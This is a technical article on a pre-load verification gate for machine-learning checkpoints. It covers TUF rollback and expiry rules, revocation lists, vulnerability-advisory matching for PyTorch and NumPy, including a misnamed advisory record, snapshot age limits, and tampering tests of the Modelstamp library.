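The Update Framework specification applies the rollback check to the trusted file "if any", so the check passes automatically on a new server, which has no stored version. Release 5 then gets through if the attacker can also supply metadata that has not yet expired. The specification requires clients to ship with trusted root keys, but the server can use these only to establish which signers to trust, not which release is the latest.

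*Mercury* also recommends shipping a recent snapshot file with the client, but this protects a new client only against rollback to versions older than that snapshot. The same limit applies to servers started from a prepared disk image, as they often are. If an operator built the image when release 4 was current, every new server starts with 4 as its stored release number and accepts release 5, even if release 5 has since been replaced or withdrawn. Operators should rebuild images after each release or withdrawal, and the gate should refuse to run when the record is missing. Otherwise an attacker could remove a server's rollback protection by deleting its record.

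A server that records only the versions it has installed has nothing to compare against when it loads a model for the first time. A snapshot file covers every model the publisher offers, so a server that keeps the last one it received can detect a rollback of a model it has never used.

#### Wrong clocks

The gate refuses valid metadata if the server's clock runs ahead and accepts expired metadata if it runs behind, so an attacker who can set the clock back can prolong a freeze. The specification still lists wrong clocks as an open question. *PEP 458* uses one-day lifetimes partly to allow for clock drift.

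Uptane, a version of TUF for vehicles, requires each device to have a secure source of time and to have a fairly recent time as soon as it is switched on. According to *[FOTA] Tech key point*, a set of engineering notes on Uptane, its devices also refuse any time earlier than one they have already seen signed with the same key. A load gate can do something similar by storing the time of its last successful check and stopping the load if the clock shows an earlier time.

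TUF clients record the time once, at the start of an update, and use it for every expiry check. A large model can therefore still load if hashing `encoder.pt` takes twenty minutes and the timestamp file expires after ten.

### CVE-2025-2888: correct rules, wrong order

The last line of the code above must run after the others. Amazon Web Services (AWS) maintains `tough`, a TUF client library written in Rust. Versions before 0.20.0 compared snapshot versions correctly but saved the new timestamp file to the cache first. OSV's *tough timestamp metadata is cached when it fails snapshot rollback check* (2025) records the result as CVE-2025-2888. The client detected and reported the rollback but kept the rejected file as trusted. It could then treat valid timestamp files as rollbacks and refuse genuine updates.

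The record does not give a sequence of version numbers, but this one would produce the fault. The client trusts timestamp 40, which points to snapshot 12. It then receives timestamp 90, which points to snapshot 9. The client refuses timestamp 90 because 9 is lower than 12, but it has already stored the number 90. It therefore also refuses the publisher's next genuine timestamp, number 41.

OSV's record gives two severity scores, which disagree. The score under version 3.1 of the CVSS scoring system lists a high effect on availability and none on integrity, while the version 4.0 score lists a high effect on integrity and none on availability. Both list no effect on confidentiality and require an attacker who already has high privileges, and the overall rating is moderate. The written description fits the 3.1 score better because it mentions only refused updates, and the fault could keep a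 server from moving to the release that replaced release 5. AWS's *Issue with tough, versions prior to 0.20.0 (Multiple CVEs)* (2025) announced the fix on 27 March 2025, and there was no workaround.

The faulty version would have passed a test that only checks whether the client refuses a bad file. The fault appears only when the client is then given a good file, which it should accept. The TUF-Conformance project, which tests clients against the specification, found the problem. A load gate can have the same fault in its own record of releases. If it stores release number 8 as soon as the signature verifies, and release 8 then fails its digest check because of a damaged download, the server can no longer go back to release 7.

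Other faults in TUF clients were more dangerous, because they let old files through:

- `tough` made the rollback check for the top-level targets file but not for files signed by roles to which the publisher had delegated part of the listing, according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-2887* (2025).
- A year later the same library turned out not to enforce expiry dates on delegated files, as GCVE's *awslabs/tough is Missing Delegated Metadata Validation* (2026) reports. Version 0.22.0 fixed it.
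- A separate client, go-tuf, made its rollback checks incorrectly for every role except root. Ecosyste.ms' *Improper Validation of Integrity Check Value in go-tuf* warns that attackers could get clients to install outdated software.

Operators are better off using a maintained client than implementing the rules themselves, but they should include that client in the gate's advisory check, along with PyTorch and NumPy.

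### Three kinds of revocation

People use the word "revocation" for three different events, and each calls for a different entry in the revocation list.

| What went wrong | What the entry has to identify | What happens to other signatures |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copied the publisher's private key | The key, and the earliest date on which the thief may have had it | Signatures provably older than that date can stand |
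| An authority issued a certificate to the wrong person | The certificate | Every signature that depends on that certificate fails, whatever its date |
| The publisher withdrew release 5 | The digest of release 5 | The publisher's other releases are unaffected |

Revoking the signing key to withdraw one model would stop every server from loading releases 6 and 7, which have nothing wrong with them. If a thief has the key, revoking only the false release the publisher has noticed is a worse mistake, because the thief can sign another.

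#### Certificate revocation lists and online status checks

Certificate authorities have two established ways to withdraw a certificate before it expires. One is a certificate revocation list, a signed file that the authority publishes regularly. The file contains the serial number and withdrawal date of each withdrawn certificate, its own issue date, and the date by which the next list will appear. The verifier downloads the list, checks the signature and dates, and searches for the certificate's serial number. The verifier cannot learn of a new withdrawal until the next list is published.

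An online status check covers one certificate at the time of use. The verifier sends the certificate's serial number to the authority's server and receives a signed answer of "good", "revoked" or "unknown" with a validity period. The answer can be more recent than a revocation list, but the verifier needs a working connection and reveals to the authority which certificate it is checking. Many programs continue if no answer arrives, so an attacker can defeat the check by blocking the request. A load gate that fails closed would refuse to load the checkpoint, so the model could not start without an answer from the authority's server. The publisher can instead attach a recent answer to the release, but a checkpoint may sit on a disk for months, and the answer will have expired by then.

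Both methods apply only to certificates, so neither can withdraw release 5 while its signer remains trusted. They also do not help when a publisher signs with a bare key pair, because there is no certificate to revoke. In these cases the gate relies on its own revocation list, or on a TUF root file that no longer contains the key.

#### Short-lived certificates

Sigstore's certificates typically last ten minutes, so they have usually expired before anyone could add them to a revocation list. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?*, an undated introduction to TUF, explains more generally that the owner of a lost short-lived key can wait for it to expire instead of revoking it.

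Securing a compromised publisher account protects only against future false signatures, because a Sigstore verifier checks whether the certificate was valid at the time of signing. If an intruder controlled the account for fifteen minutes and signed a false release, that signature will still verify years later. The publisher has to revoke the false release by its digest, or tell users to distrust everything the account signed during those fifteen minutes.

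#### Which signatures survive a key theft

Suppose a publisher signed release 6 with a long-lived key on 2 February. A thief copied the key on 10 March, and the publisher signed release 7 on 20 March before discovering the theft on 1 April. Release 6 is safe because only the publisher had the key when it was signed. The gate can keep accepting it only if it can verify that the signature was made in February.

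The signing time has to come from a party the thief does not control, because the thief can write "2 February" in a manifest of their own. A public log can provide it by recording when each signature arrived, and a timestamping service can provide it by signing a digest together with the current time. The gate then refuses any signature by the stolen key that has no recorded time or a recorded time on or after 10 March. This also rules out the genuine release 7, so the publisher must sign it again with a new key.

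The date from which a key is revoked determines which of its signatures are still accepted. If a thief uses a stolen key in March and the publisher revokes it from 1 April, the day it discovers the theft, the March signatures still pass. The standard format for certificate revocation lists therefore lets an entry give the date the key may first have been unsafe, separately from the revocation date. A publisher that doesn't know when the key was stolen should use the last day it is sure the key was safe. If nobody recorded the signing times, no signature by that key can be trusted on its own.

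Under TUF, a publisher whose key is stolen replaces it in the root file and signs a new targets file that lists every release it still supports. Clients then reject every signature by the old key, so it doesn't matter when each was made. In *PEP 458*, Kuppusamy and colleagues set out the steps for PyPI: replace the keys, compare every listed file with the last snapshot from before the theft, restore any that do not match, raise the version numbers and issue a new timestamp. The comparison requires a trustworthy old copy, so they also recommend separate mirrors or offline records of the digests.

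A new root file must carry enough signatures from the old root keys to meet the old file's threshold, and enough from the new keys to meet its own. A server that has been off for a year downloads each root file it missed, in order, and checks its signatures before moving to the next. If thieves have enough root keys to meet the threshold, the operator has to install a new root file outside the normal update process.

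### Protecting the revocation list itself

The revocation list is a file that an attacker would like to replace, so the acceptance rule has to apply to it as well. A simple list for the gate might look like this, with shortened identifiers:

```json
{
  "version": 12,
  "expires": "2026-12-06T09:00:00Z",
  "revoked": [
    {"type": "release", "digest": "b81e..."},
    {"type": "key", "id": "77d0...",
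     "distrust_from": "2026-03-10T00:00:00Z"}
  ]
}
```

Without a signature, anyone who can alter the revocation list can delete the entry for release 5. If the list is signed but has no version number, an attacker can present an old list that the publisher signed before withdrawing release 5. With version numbers, a server that has already stored list 12 will refuse list 11. A server that never received list 12 will accept list 11 until it expires. The advisory snapshot needs an age limit for the same reason.

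The publisher should sign the list and its releases with different keys. Otherwise someone who steals the release key can sign a list 13 with no entries and a distant expiry date, which passes all three conditions. Morphir's specification also makes revocation permanent. A later targets file must not restore a revoked release, and a client that has learned of a revocation records it and keeps enforcing it offline. A gate can do the same by keeping every entry it has accepted. A publisher that revokes something by mistake then has to issue a corrected release under a new number.

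The publisher can also put the list among TUF's target files. The targets role then signs it offline, and the timestamp role confirms daily that it is still current, so nobody has to use an offline key every day. The snapshot file prevents an attacker from pairing an old list with a new set of releases.

PyPI's design has no separate revocation list for packages. To withdraw a package, PyPI removes its entry from the listing and signs the listing again. This is safer than a revocation list because a release with no entry is rejected rather than accepted. A publisher with a handful of models can easily maintain a list of current releases, but it should not delete a model's whole record. *Mercury* warns that if clients forget the version numbers of deleted projects, an attacker who controls the repository can reset them and start a rollback. When the paper appeared, the software platforms Docker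 and Flynn both kept the entries of deleted projects for that reason.

Morphir distinguishes withdrawals by severity. A "yanked" release no longer appears when a user asks for the latest version, but the user can still request it by its exact number. A "revoked" release cannot be selected at all, and an installed copy will not start once the client has received the revocation notice. Yanking would suit a release with disappointing accuracy, but release 5 should be revoked because its training data was tampered with.

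### When expiry blocks a legitimate load

Expiry dates can stop a server from loading a good model. Sigstore's introduction calls regular re-signing by far the most controversial part of TUF, and argues that it replaces one threat with others. An attacker can no longer keep a server on an old release unnoticed, but can make the metadata expire by cutting off the network. The publisher can cause the same failure by forgetting to re-sign. The introduction advises most open-source projects against regular re-signing.

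The TUF specification guarantees that an attack will not get bad files accepted, but not that the client will always be able to update. An attacker who controls the connection can block updates with or without expiry dates, but the dates let the client notice. TUF leaves the response to the application. This reasoning justifies expiry dates well against attackers, but less well when publishers forget to re-sign, since a missed signature would do no harm in a system without expiry dates.

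*Mercury* describes an optional safeguard in which administrators sign a snapshot with offline keys every month, which would help servers that had not updated for a long time. Docker and Flynn both left it out, partly because of the work of managing the extra keys and partly out of concern that an administrator would forget to sign and users would think they were under attack.

Automation and a margin for error reduce the risk. Sigstore's introduction suggests refreshing the metadata two or three times as often as necessary and alerting someone after every failure, so that nothing stops working until several alerts have gone unanswered. Red Hat's *Updating The Update Framework metadata files* uses a 10-day timestamp lifetime in its example, compared with one day at PyPI. The longer lifetime gives staff more time to repair a broken signing job, but it also gives an attacker more time to hide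 a withdrawal.

Morphir reduces the damage from expired metadata by blocking only the selection and installation of releases. An installed release still starts after the client rechecks its files, unless the client knows of a revocation. *PEP 458* recommends a manual override for the `pip` installer, with the deliberately off-putting name `--unsafely-disable-package-verification`.

When the metadata has expired, a load gate can refuse any release that the server has not loaded before. For releases the server has already accepted, the operator can allow a fixed grace period so that a restart during an outage doesn't take the service down. This grace period adds to the time an attacker can gain from a freeze attack. With timestamps that expire after 24 hours and a three-day grace period, a server could keep reloading a withdrawn release for up to four days after the last genuine timestamp.

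## What the advisory records for PyTorch and NumPy show

Check 6 compares the software that will read release 7 with published records of that software's flaws. Suppose two servers hold identical copies of release 7, one running PyTorch 2.9.1 and the other 2.10.0. The gate on the 2.9.1 server should refuse the load because that version has a known flaw in the code that reads checkpoints, but the gate on the 2.10.0 server doesn't have to refuse for that reason. The refusal is based on the PyTorch version and is not evidence about release 7 itself. A loader with no matching advisories can still load a harmful model.

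### How the gate finds a match

A flaw usually gets a CVE number, an identifier that all the main databases share. GitHub publishes advisories under numbers beginning with GHSA, and the Python Packaging Authority (PyPA) uses numbers beginning with PYSEC. OSV copies both sets into one format, so a single flaw often has several OSV records, which list one another's numbers as aliases.

A gate needs five fields from a record. These are their values in OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* (2025):

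| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| `ecosystem` | PyPI |
| `name` | `torch` |
| `introduced` | 0 |
| `fixed` | 2.6.0 |
| `versions` | A list of 38 releases, the oldest 1.0.0 and the newest 2.5.1 |

The ecosystem is the catalogue that supplied the package, and the name must be the one used there. `introduced: 0` means that the flaw has been present since the earliest version, and `fixed` gives the first version without it. The gate should refuse any installed version at or above `introduced` and below `fixed`.

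Version numbers need their own comparison rules, because text order puts 2.10.0 before 2.9.1:

```python
from packaging.version import Version

def in_range(installed, introduced, fixed):
    return Version(introduced) <= Version(installed) < Version(fixed)

in_range("2.9.1", "0", "2.10.0")   # True: 2.9.1 has the flaw
"2.9.1" < "2.10.0"                 # False: text order gets it wrong
```

A gate that compared the numbers as text would treat 2.9.1 as newer than the fix and let it through.

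The `versions` list is less reliable than the range because many installed copies of PyTorch carry a suffix for the hardware they support, such as `2.9.1+cu126`. Lists of plain version numbers don't include that string, but `in_range` handles it correctly. The gate should therefore test the range first and fall back on the list.

The gate also has to check the copy of PyTorch that will be used. A server may have several Python environments, each with its own PyTorch version, and scanning the wrong environment gives the version of a different copy. Calling `importlib.metadata.version("torch")` in the process that will load the checkpoint avoids this mistake.

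### Two PyTorch flaws and a disputed NumPy flaw

The record above describes CVE-2025-32434. Ji'an Zhou found that a checkpoint could run commands even when the caller passed `weights_only=True`, PyTorch's restricted mode. Zhou noted that PyTorch's documentation called this mode safe, so careful users would have chosen it. The flaw affects releases 1.0.0 through 2.5.1, and OSV lists GitHub's rating of critical. PyTorch's developers fixed it in version 2.6.0, which also made the restricted mode the default. On a server running version 2.5.1, step 7 of the gate would use the right setting but still not stop the attack.

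Zhou also found CVE-2026-24747, a different failure in the same mode. OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) attributes it to two missing checks. Pickle's SETITEM and SETITEMS opcodes add entries to a dictionary, but the unpickler also applied them to objects of other types, which could corrupt memory. It also didn't check that a block of storage held as many numbers as the checkpoint declared, so a file could declare a million and supply a thousand. An attacker might use the memory corruption to run code. Version 2.10.0 fixes the vulnerability. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added an assessment to the CVE record on 30 January 2026, listing no known exploitation but a "total" technical impact.

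The NumPy flaw, CVE-2019-6446, differs in that it concerns a default that worked as NumPy's developers had designed it. Before version 1.16.3, `numpy.load` would unpickle object arrays unless the caller told it not to. OSV's *CVE-2019-6446* (2019) notes that third parties dispute the flaw because the behaviour has legitimate uses, such as loading object arrays from "trusted and authenticated sources".

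That difference affects what an operator can do before upgrading. A gate that passes `allow_pickle=False` avoids the NumPy flaw even on an older version, if that version accepts the argument. PyTorch has no equivalent setting, because `weights_only=True` is the mode with the flaws and `weights_only=False` lets a file run arbitrary code. An operator who cannot upgrade PyTorch can ask the publisher for a safetensors file instead.

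Severity scores do not capture this difference. The CVSS details in the NumPy record give a score of 9.8 out of 10, with the attack rated as needing no user action. CVE-2026-24747 scores 8.8 because it is rated as needing a user to load the file. In practice, both attacks need a person or program to load a crafted file. A gate that blocked only critical flaws (9.0 or higher) would accept PyTorch 2.9.1, which has no argument that prevents the attack, but block an old NumPy version that does.

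### Whether a trusted signature excuses a vulnerable loader

The NumPy dispute suggests an argument against check 6. If only the publisher can produce files that pass the signature and digest checks, an attacker can't get a crafted checkpoint to the flawed unpickler. The operator of a PyTorch 2.9.1 server could then ignore the advisory and keep loading release 7.

The argument assumes, however, that everything the publisher signs is harmless. A thief with the publisher's key could sign a false release 8. The thief could use it to supply bad weights to a patched server, but might take control of every vulnerable server that loads it. Upgrading the loader therefore limits the damage when the signature check accepts a malicious file.

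An honest publisher can cause the same problem by downloading an encoder from a public site, putting the file into release 7 unchanged and signing the manifest without examining the pickle inside. The signature would still correctly identify the publisher. The server may also load checkpoints that never pass through the gate, such as files uploaded by customers.

The dispute also concerns a feature that people use on purpose. A publisher who ships object arrays knows that they need pickle, and a customer who passes `allow_pickle=True` accepts the risk. By contrast, no legitimate checkpoint needs the memory corruption in CVE-2026-24747, so the flaw has no benefit to weigh against the danger. In Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24747 python-torch* (2026), a Fedora bug report, Alexander Lent argues that any vulnerability in the restricted mode is a real security issue because users expect the function to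 be safe.

A trusted signature can justify a short delay in upgrading. The operator might let a vulnerable loader read signed releases for a week while testing the new version, and have the gate enforce the end date. The vulnerable loader should not read unsigned files during that week.

### A record under the wrong name

PyTorch's package on PyPI is called `torch`, but GitHub's record for CVE-2026-24747 names the PyPI package `pytorch`. OSV's copy of the record lists two affected versions, 0.1.2 and 1.0.2. The `torch` package has no version 1.0.2; its releases go from 1.0.1 to 1.1.0. A pre-load check on a server with `torch` 2.9.1 would search for advisories about `torch`, miss this one and allow the checkpoint to load.

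The name probably came from the project, since the CVE record gives both vendor and product as `pytorch` and does not mention PyPI. GitHub's *Inside the Advisory Database and what happens when vulnerability volume breaks records* (2026) tells people who report flaws to use the package registry's name rather than the project's, because otherwise affected users may never get an alert. It also says GitHub's review includes matching each flaw to the correct package. GitHub had marked this advisory as reviewed, and had used the correct name for CVE-2025-32434 nine months earlier.

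Other databases repeated the error. GCVE's *GHSA-63CW-57P8-FM3P* (2026) preserves GitHub's record as of 29 January 2026, which already had the wrong name. GitLab's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) files the flaw under `pytorch` in the PyPI part of its database. PyPA published OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1856* (2026) on 7 July with the same name and description. A gate that checked all of these would not get independent confirmation. The security company Mend had the right name by April. Mend.io's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) lists `torch` for Python and `pytorch` for Conda, another package manager.

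PyPA's other record, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2286* (2026), names `torch` and lists every release from 1.0.0 to 2.9.1. Its publication date, 27 January 2026, does not show when the record entered PyPA's database. The timestamp matches, to the second, the time at which the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) published the flaw. OSV's *PYSEC-2025-41* (2025), PyPA's record for CVE-2025-32434, also carries NVD's time. The date is therefore not evidence that the databases had the right name within hours of GitHub's advisory.

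The record numbers give a better estimate. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Python Packaging Advisory Database*, contributors submit entries without a number, which an automated process handles later. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-233* (2026), about an unrelated package, dates from 25 June, and its *PYSEC-2026-1970* (2026), about another PyTorch flaw, from 7 July. Number 2286 probably came after both, and it existed by 13 July, when it was last modified. If the numbers run in order, a gate that matched PyPI names in the GitHub and PyPA records would have missed the flaw for 161 to 167 days after GitHub's advisory. The commit history of PyPA's database would give the exact day. The evidence for GitHub's record is firmer, because it had the wrong name on 29 January and still had it 121 days later, on 30 May.

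#### Guarding against a bad record

The correct name depends on where the package came from, so an operator cannot solve the problem by treating `torch` and `pytorch` as the same name everywhere.

| Source of the installed copy | Name of the PyTorch package |
|---|---|
| PyPI | `torch` |
| Conda | `pytorch` |
| Debian | `pytorch` (source package) |
| Ubuntu | `pytorch` (source package), `python3-torch` (installed package) |
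| Azure Linux | `pytorch` |
| Fedora | `python-torch` |

For PyPI alone, the gate can search under both names and apply any match to `torch`. It must then compare version ranges. GitHub's range, 0 to 2.10.0, correctly includes `torch` 2.9.1, but OSV's list of two versions does not.

A minimum version in the gate's configuration does not depend on package names. Someone who reads PyTorch's security announcements could have set the minimum to 2.10.0 on 27 January 2026, and the gate would have refused 2.9.1 from that day. A person has to maintain the minimum, so it works best alongside the automatic lookup.

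The gate can also test each new snapshot by looking up versions known to be vulnerable. If a lookup for `torch` 2.5.1 does not return CVE-2025-32434, the snapshot or the matching code is faulty, and the gate should keep using the previous snapshot until someone investigates. This test catches broken lookups, but not a misnamed record for a flaw the operator doesn't know about.

Some OSV records do not name a PyPI package. OSV's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026), converted directly from the CVE record, identifies PyTorch by its source-code repository. The NumPy record also identifies the package by its repository. Its description covers every version before 1.16.3, but its version list omits the whole 1.15 series, and another field gives 1.16.0 as the last affected version, although 1.16.1 and 1.16.2 are also vulnerable. A gate should follow the aliases to the GitHub and PyPA records before it reports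 that a package has no match.

### How long a vulnerable loader can pass

PyTorch's developers released both fixes before the advisories appeared. Between each release and its advisory, even a snapshot of the advisory records downloaded that morning would not have mentioned the flaw. The release dates come from the newsletter Weekly Project News for version 2.6.0 and from PyTorch (2026) for version 2.10.0.

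| Flaw | Release with the fix | Advisory | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-32434 | `torch` 2.6.0, 29 January 2025 | 18 April 2025 | 79 days |
| CVE-2026-24747 | `torch` 2.10.0, 21 January 2026 | 27 January 2026 | 6 days |
| CVE-2019-6446 | NumPy 1.16.3 | 16 January 2019 | None: the advisory came first |

The gate's own snapshot adds a further delay. Let D be the number of days from the fixed release to the advisory, and let A be the greatest snapshot age that the gate accepts. A snapshot made just before the advisory remains acceptable for another A days, so the gate may go on passing the vulnerable loader until

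> D + A days after the fixed release.

With a five-day limit on the snapshot's age, a gate could accept a vulnerable version for at most 84 days after the fixed release for CVE-2025-32434, and 11 days for CVE-2026-24747. These limits assume that the advisory names the right package, that the snapshot's supplier includes it at once, and that the gate runs before every load. The first assumption fails for CVE-2026-24747 because of the wrong package name. If the correct PyPA record appeared between 7 and 13 July, a gate that relied on it could have accepted PyTorch 2.9.1 for 172 to 178 days after the release of 2.10.0.

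Daily snapshots would shorten each of these periods by four days. Four days is more than a third of 11 days but less than 5% of 84, so beyond a certain point an operator gains more by upgrading sooner than by refreshing the snapshot more often. A rule to install each new PyTorch release within 30 days would have put 2.6.0 on the server by 28 February 2025, 49 days before the advisory. Frequent upgrades can also cause problems, since the new default in 2.6.0 stopped some programs from loading their checkpoints.

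The bound starts on the day of the fixed release, so it excludes the time when the flaw existed and nobody could install a repaired version. Attackers may have known about the flaw before the advisory. PyTorch is open source, so from the day of the release anyone could compare the old and new code and look for the repair.

The NumPy advisory came out when 1.16.0 was apparently the newest release, and the next two releases still had the flaw. A gate that refused every version matching the advisory would have rejected all available versions of NumPy until 1.16.3. Operators could have avoided a shutdown by making an exception that required `allow_pickle=False`.

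Publication delays may have grown since these cases. GitHub published 1,560 reviewed advisories in May 2026, more than five times its usual monthly number. From mid-April, review times rose to about a week and then, for many advisories, to several weeks, although GitHub handles critical flaws first. Unreviewed records are visible in the meantime, but GitHub has not confirmed which package they affect. For a gate that uses only reviewed records, D should include the wait for review.

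### When the snapshot is too old

Grype, a vulnerability scanner made by the security company Anchore, sets a maximum age for its vulnerability database. According to Anchore's *Vulnerability Database*, Grype keeps a local copy and looks for an update each time it starts. If the copy is more than five days old, the scan fails. The setting `db.max-allowed-built-age` changes the limit, and `db.validate-age: false` turns the check off.

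Grype measures its database's age from the day Anchore built it, not the day the user downloaded it. A load gate should do the same, because otherwise downloading an old file again would make it appear fresh. The gate also still needs the version check, because an attacker could swap in a slightly older snapshot that is within the age limit.

In December 2023 this limit stopped scans at GitLab, a company that hosts code and runs automated checks on it. GitLab normally built a new scanner image every day, containing a current copy of the database. GitLab's issue *Failure of grype image publishing pipeline caused scan job failures* reports that builds failed for several days for two of the three scanner versions GitLab maintained. On 22 December the databases in the existing images passed the five-day limit, and customers' scans began to fail. The issue, which began with a customer's support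 ticket, proposes letting scans finish even when no new image has appeared for five days or more.

That request makes sense for a scanner whose reports people read, because a week-old report still lists most known flaws and readers can allow for its age. The request makes less sense for a load gate, because nobody reviews the result before the program opens the checkpoint. If the gate skips check 6 whenever the snapshot is old, an attacker who can block updates can turn the check off.

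A strict limit can also cause outages. When the snapshot expires overnight, PyTorch and release 7 have not changed, and the only new risk is that someone has published a flaw since the last update. If the gate refuses every load, a fault at the database supplier can keep a model offline after a routine restart. Repeated failures also give staff a reason to set `db.validate-age: false` and leave it there, which removes the limit.

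The gate should refuse any loader that matches an advisory in its snapshot, however old the snapshot is, because the flaw is still there. An expired snapshot may lack newer advisories, though, so finding no match in it is poor evidence that the loader has no known flaws. In that case, the gate could apply the same kind of grace period as for expired metadata, but only if the same loader version has already loaded the release on that server. The extra days count towards A in the bound.

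#### Servers without an internet connection

An offline server has to get its snapshots some other way. GitLab's *Docs*, an issue about the manual for offline container scanning, warns that scans may fail once a stored image is more than five days old, and asks for the manual to make clear that customers must update those images regularly. A team that carries updates into a secure building once a week cannot meet that five-day limit.

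Such a team should set the limit to match its deliveries. With weekly deliveries of a database built the day before, the snapshot is eight days old just before the next one arrives. A limit of ten days leaves two days for a late delivery. The bound for CVE-2025-32434 would rise from 84 to 89 days, and for CVE-2026-24747 from 11 to 16. Accepting five more days is reasonable if it means the gate can stay switched on. A team that receives updates only every three months faces a much larger increase, so it should arrange for someone to bring in urgent advisories separately.

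### Versions patched by Linux distributions

Linux distributions often fix a flaw by copying the fix into an older version of the program, a practice called backporting, and changing only the revision number at the end. Microsoft's Azure Linux did this for CVE-2026-24747. OSV's *AZL-75293* (2026) lists `pytorch` 2.2.2-11 as the first fixed package. A gate that compared 2.2.2 with PyPI's range would refuse this package even though it contains the fix, because 2.2.2 is lower than 2.10.0.

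The gate therefore has to find out who built the installed copy. It should check a copy from PyPI against PyPI records. For a copy from the distribution, it should get the full version, including the revision, from the distribution's package manager and check that against the distribution's records. Python's version lookup may return only 2.2.2, which does not distinguish revision 11 from the unrepaired revision 10. If the server has both copies, the gate must check the one that Python will import.

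Other distributions were slower to provide a fix. Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* lists PyTorch 1.13.1 in the bookworm release and 2.6.0 in trixie as still vulnerable in November 2026. Debian classed the flaw as a minor issue and issued no security advisory for either release, while Red Hat rated it "Important". Debian's development branch received the fix with version 2.12.0. A server that installed PyTorch through trixie's package manager could have every available update and still be vulnerable ten months after PyTorch released the fix. Trixie's 2.6.0 does include the fix for CVE-2025-32434.

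Distributions also need to find the right patch before they can copy it. Lent found that the commit and bug number in NVD's entry seemed unrelated to the flaw, and searched PyTorch's repository for the actual change. NVD's *CVE-2026-24747 Detail* (2026) later marked one of its links as broken. Fedora's bug report remained open in May 2026, a week before support for Fedora 42 ended.

A distribution may not yet have determined whether its releases are affected. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-24747* gives the status of two releases as "Needs evaluation". OSV's *UBUNTU-CVE-2026-24747* turns this into a range that starts at 0 and has no fixed version, so a gate would treat every build in those releases as vulnerable. That is the right result for a gate that fails closed, but an operator should know that Ubuntu has not confirmed that those builds are vulnerable.

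### Advisories that no upgrade can clear

A gate that refused every version matching an advisory would soon refuse every version of PyTorch. OSV's *GHSA-rrmf-rvhw-rf47* (2025), a low-severity advisory, lists all releases up to 2.12.0 as affected and gives no fixed version. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-139* (2026) covers CVE-2026-4538, a flaw in the loader for PyTorch's newer `pt2` file format. According to its description, an exploit is public and PyTorch's developers had not responded to an early report.

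On 4 December 2026, Debian listed 39 unresolved PyTorch flaws across its releases. Its development branch, which has PyTorch 2.14.1, was still vulnerable to 18 of them. Eight were new entries with no fix in any Debian release, and several of those concern deserialization. Other entries are unrelated to opening files, such as those for functions that return wrong numbers.

For each match, the operator has to decide whether the server uses the affected code. Release 7 contains an ordinary `encoder.pt`, which the gate opens with `torch.load`. One of the eight new flaws is in `load_state_dict_from_url`, which downloads a checkpoint and loads it in a single call. The gate never calls that function, and should not, because it leaves no chance to check the file before loading it. The operator can record an exception for this flaw if the model's own program does not call the function either. The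 same reasoning applies to another of the eight, in the code that parses `pt2` files, as long as the publisher does not switch to that format.

Each exception should list one CVE number, one loader version, the reason, and an expiry date. If release 8 arrives as a `pt2` file, the exception for the `pt2` flaw is no longer valid, and the gate should block the release until someone reviews the exception again.

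## What fault tests of load gates found

A gate can follow the right rules and still let a bad file through, as the faults in `tough` showed. Developers look for such mistakes with fault tests, in which they damage a release on purpose and check whether the gate refuses it. Few people have published tests like this for model files. The most detailed set is for Modelstamp, a Python library for saving and loading models, which the independent researcher Anagha Dhekne described in September 2026.

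### Modelstamp's manifest and checks

When a program saves a model through Modelstamp, the library writes a sidecar file next to the model file. The sidecar for `model.joblib` is `model.joblib.manifest.json`. It records the model file's name, size and SHA-256 digest, the model's Python class, and whether pickle or joblib (a library that builds on pickle) wrote the file. It also records the Python version, the platform and the installed versions of up to nine data-science packages.

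Anyone who can write to the folder can rewrite a plain manifest, so Modelstamp optionally protects manifests with HMAC, the shared-secret method suggested in Python's manual. HMAC works on bytes, so the library first puts the manifest into a fixed form, with sorted keys and no extra spaces. Otherwise, the same facts could produce different codes. A server can hold several secrets, each with an identifier, and it then refuses any manifest that names an unknown secret or has no code.

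According to *Modelstamp*, the `load()` function works in this order:

1. Read the manifest and check that its fields are well formed.
2. Check the HMAC code, if the caller uses one.
3. Find out from the manifest whether to use pickle or joblib.
4. Confirm that the model file exists.
5. Compare the file's size with the manifest, then its digest.
6. Compare the Python and package versions with the recorded ones.
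7. Deserialize the file.

Authentication comes before step 3 because the manifest determines which library will read the file. Sizes are compared before digests so that a truncated download fails without any hashing. A failure in any of steps 1 to 5 stops the load. The order matches that of the release 7 gate, but Modelstamp lacks checks 1, 4 and 5, which cover file ownership, the revocation list and the stored release number.

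### Four rejections and four acceptances

Dhekne wrote eight tampering scenarios, predicted the result of each from the design, and ran them on simple Python objects instead of real models. All eight results matched the predictions.

| What the attacker does | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the model file only | Rejected | The digest does not match |
| Changes the digest in an unsigned manifest only | Rejected | The digest does not match |
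| Replaces a signed pair with an unsigned one | Rejected | The server requires a code |
| Replaces a pair and signs it with another key | Rejected | The code is invalid |
| Replaces the file and its unsigned manifest | Accepted | The new pair is consistent |
| Edits the model's description in an unsigned manifest | Accepted | Nothing protects the description |
| Replaces a pair and signs it with the shared key | Accepted | The code is valid |
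| Puts back an older signed pair | Accepted | The code is still valid |

In the second scenario, Modelstamp rejects a genuine model file because it cannot determine which of the two files changed. Someone who can write only to the manifest can therefore keep a server from loading its model, but cannot make the server load a different one.

Replacing both files works because an unsigned manifest proves only that the two files agree. The two rejections that involve keys show how HMAC prevents this. Both depend on the server requiring an HMAC code, since an attacker could otherwise leave it out.

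Editing the description does not change the model, but the same unsigned manifest also lists which packages step 6 should compare. An attacker could empty that list, and step 6 would then find no changed packages. Dhekne did not test this case, but it follows from the manifest's layout.

Forgery by a holder of the shared key is more serious, and HMAC cannot prevent it. If a publisher gives one secret to 40 customers, an intruder on any customer's server can produce a false release that the other 39 will accept, and the HMAC will not show who made it. The publisher could give each customer a different secret, but would then need 40 manifests for each release. A public-key signature avoids this problem, although a thief with the publisher's private key could still forge releases.

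An attacker can replay an old release without the key. Suppose the publisher signed releases 5 and 7 with the same secret, and an attacker kept a copy of release 5 and its manifest. If the attacker puts both back on the server, the digest matches the file, and the authentication code is the one the publisher computed. The manifest includes its creation time, but Modelstamp has no later time to compare it with. The rollback rule in check 5 adds that comparison.

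### Changes in the installed packages

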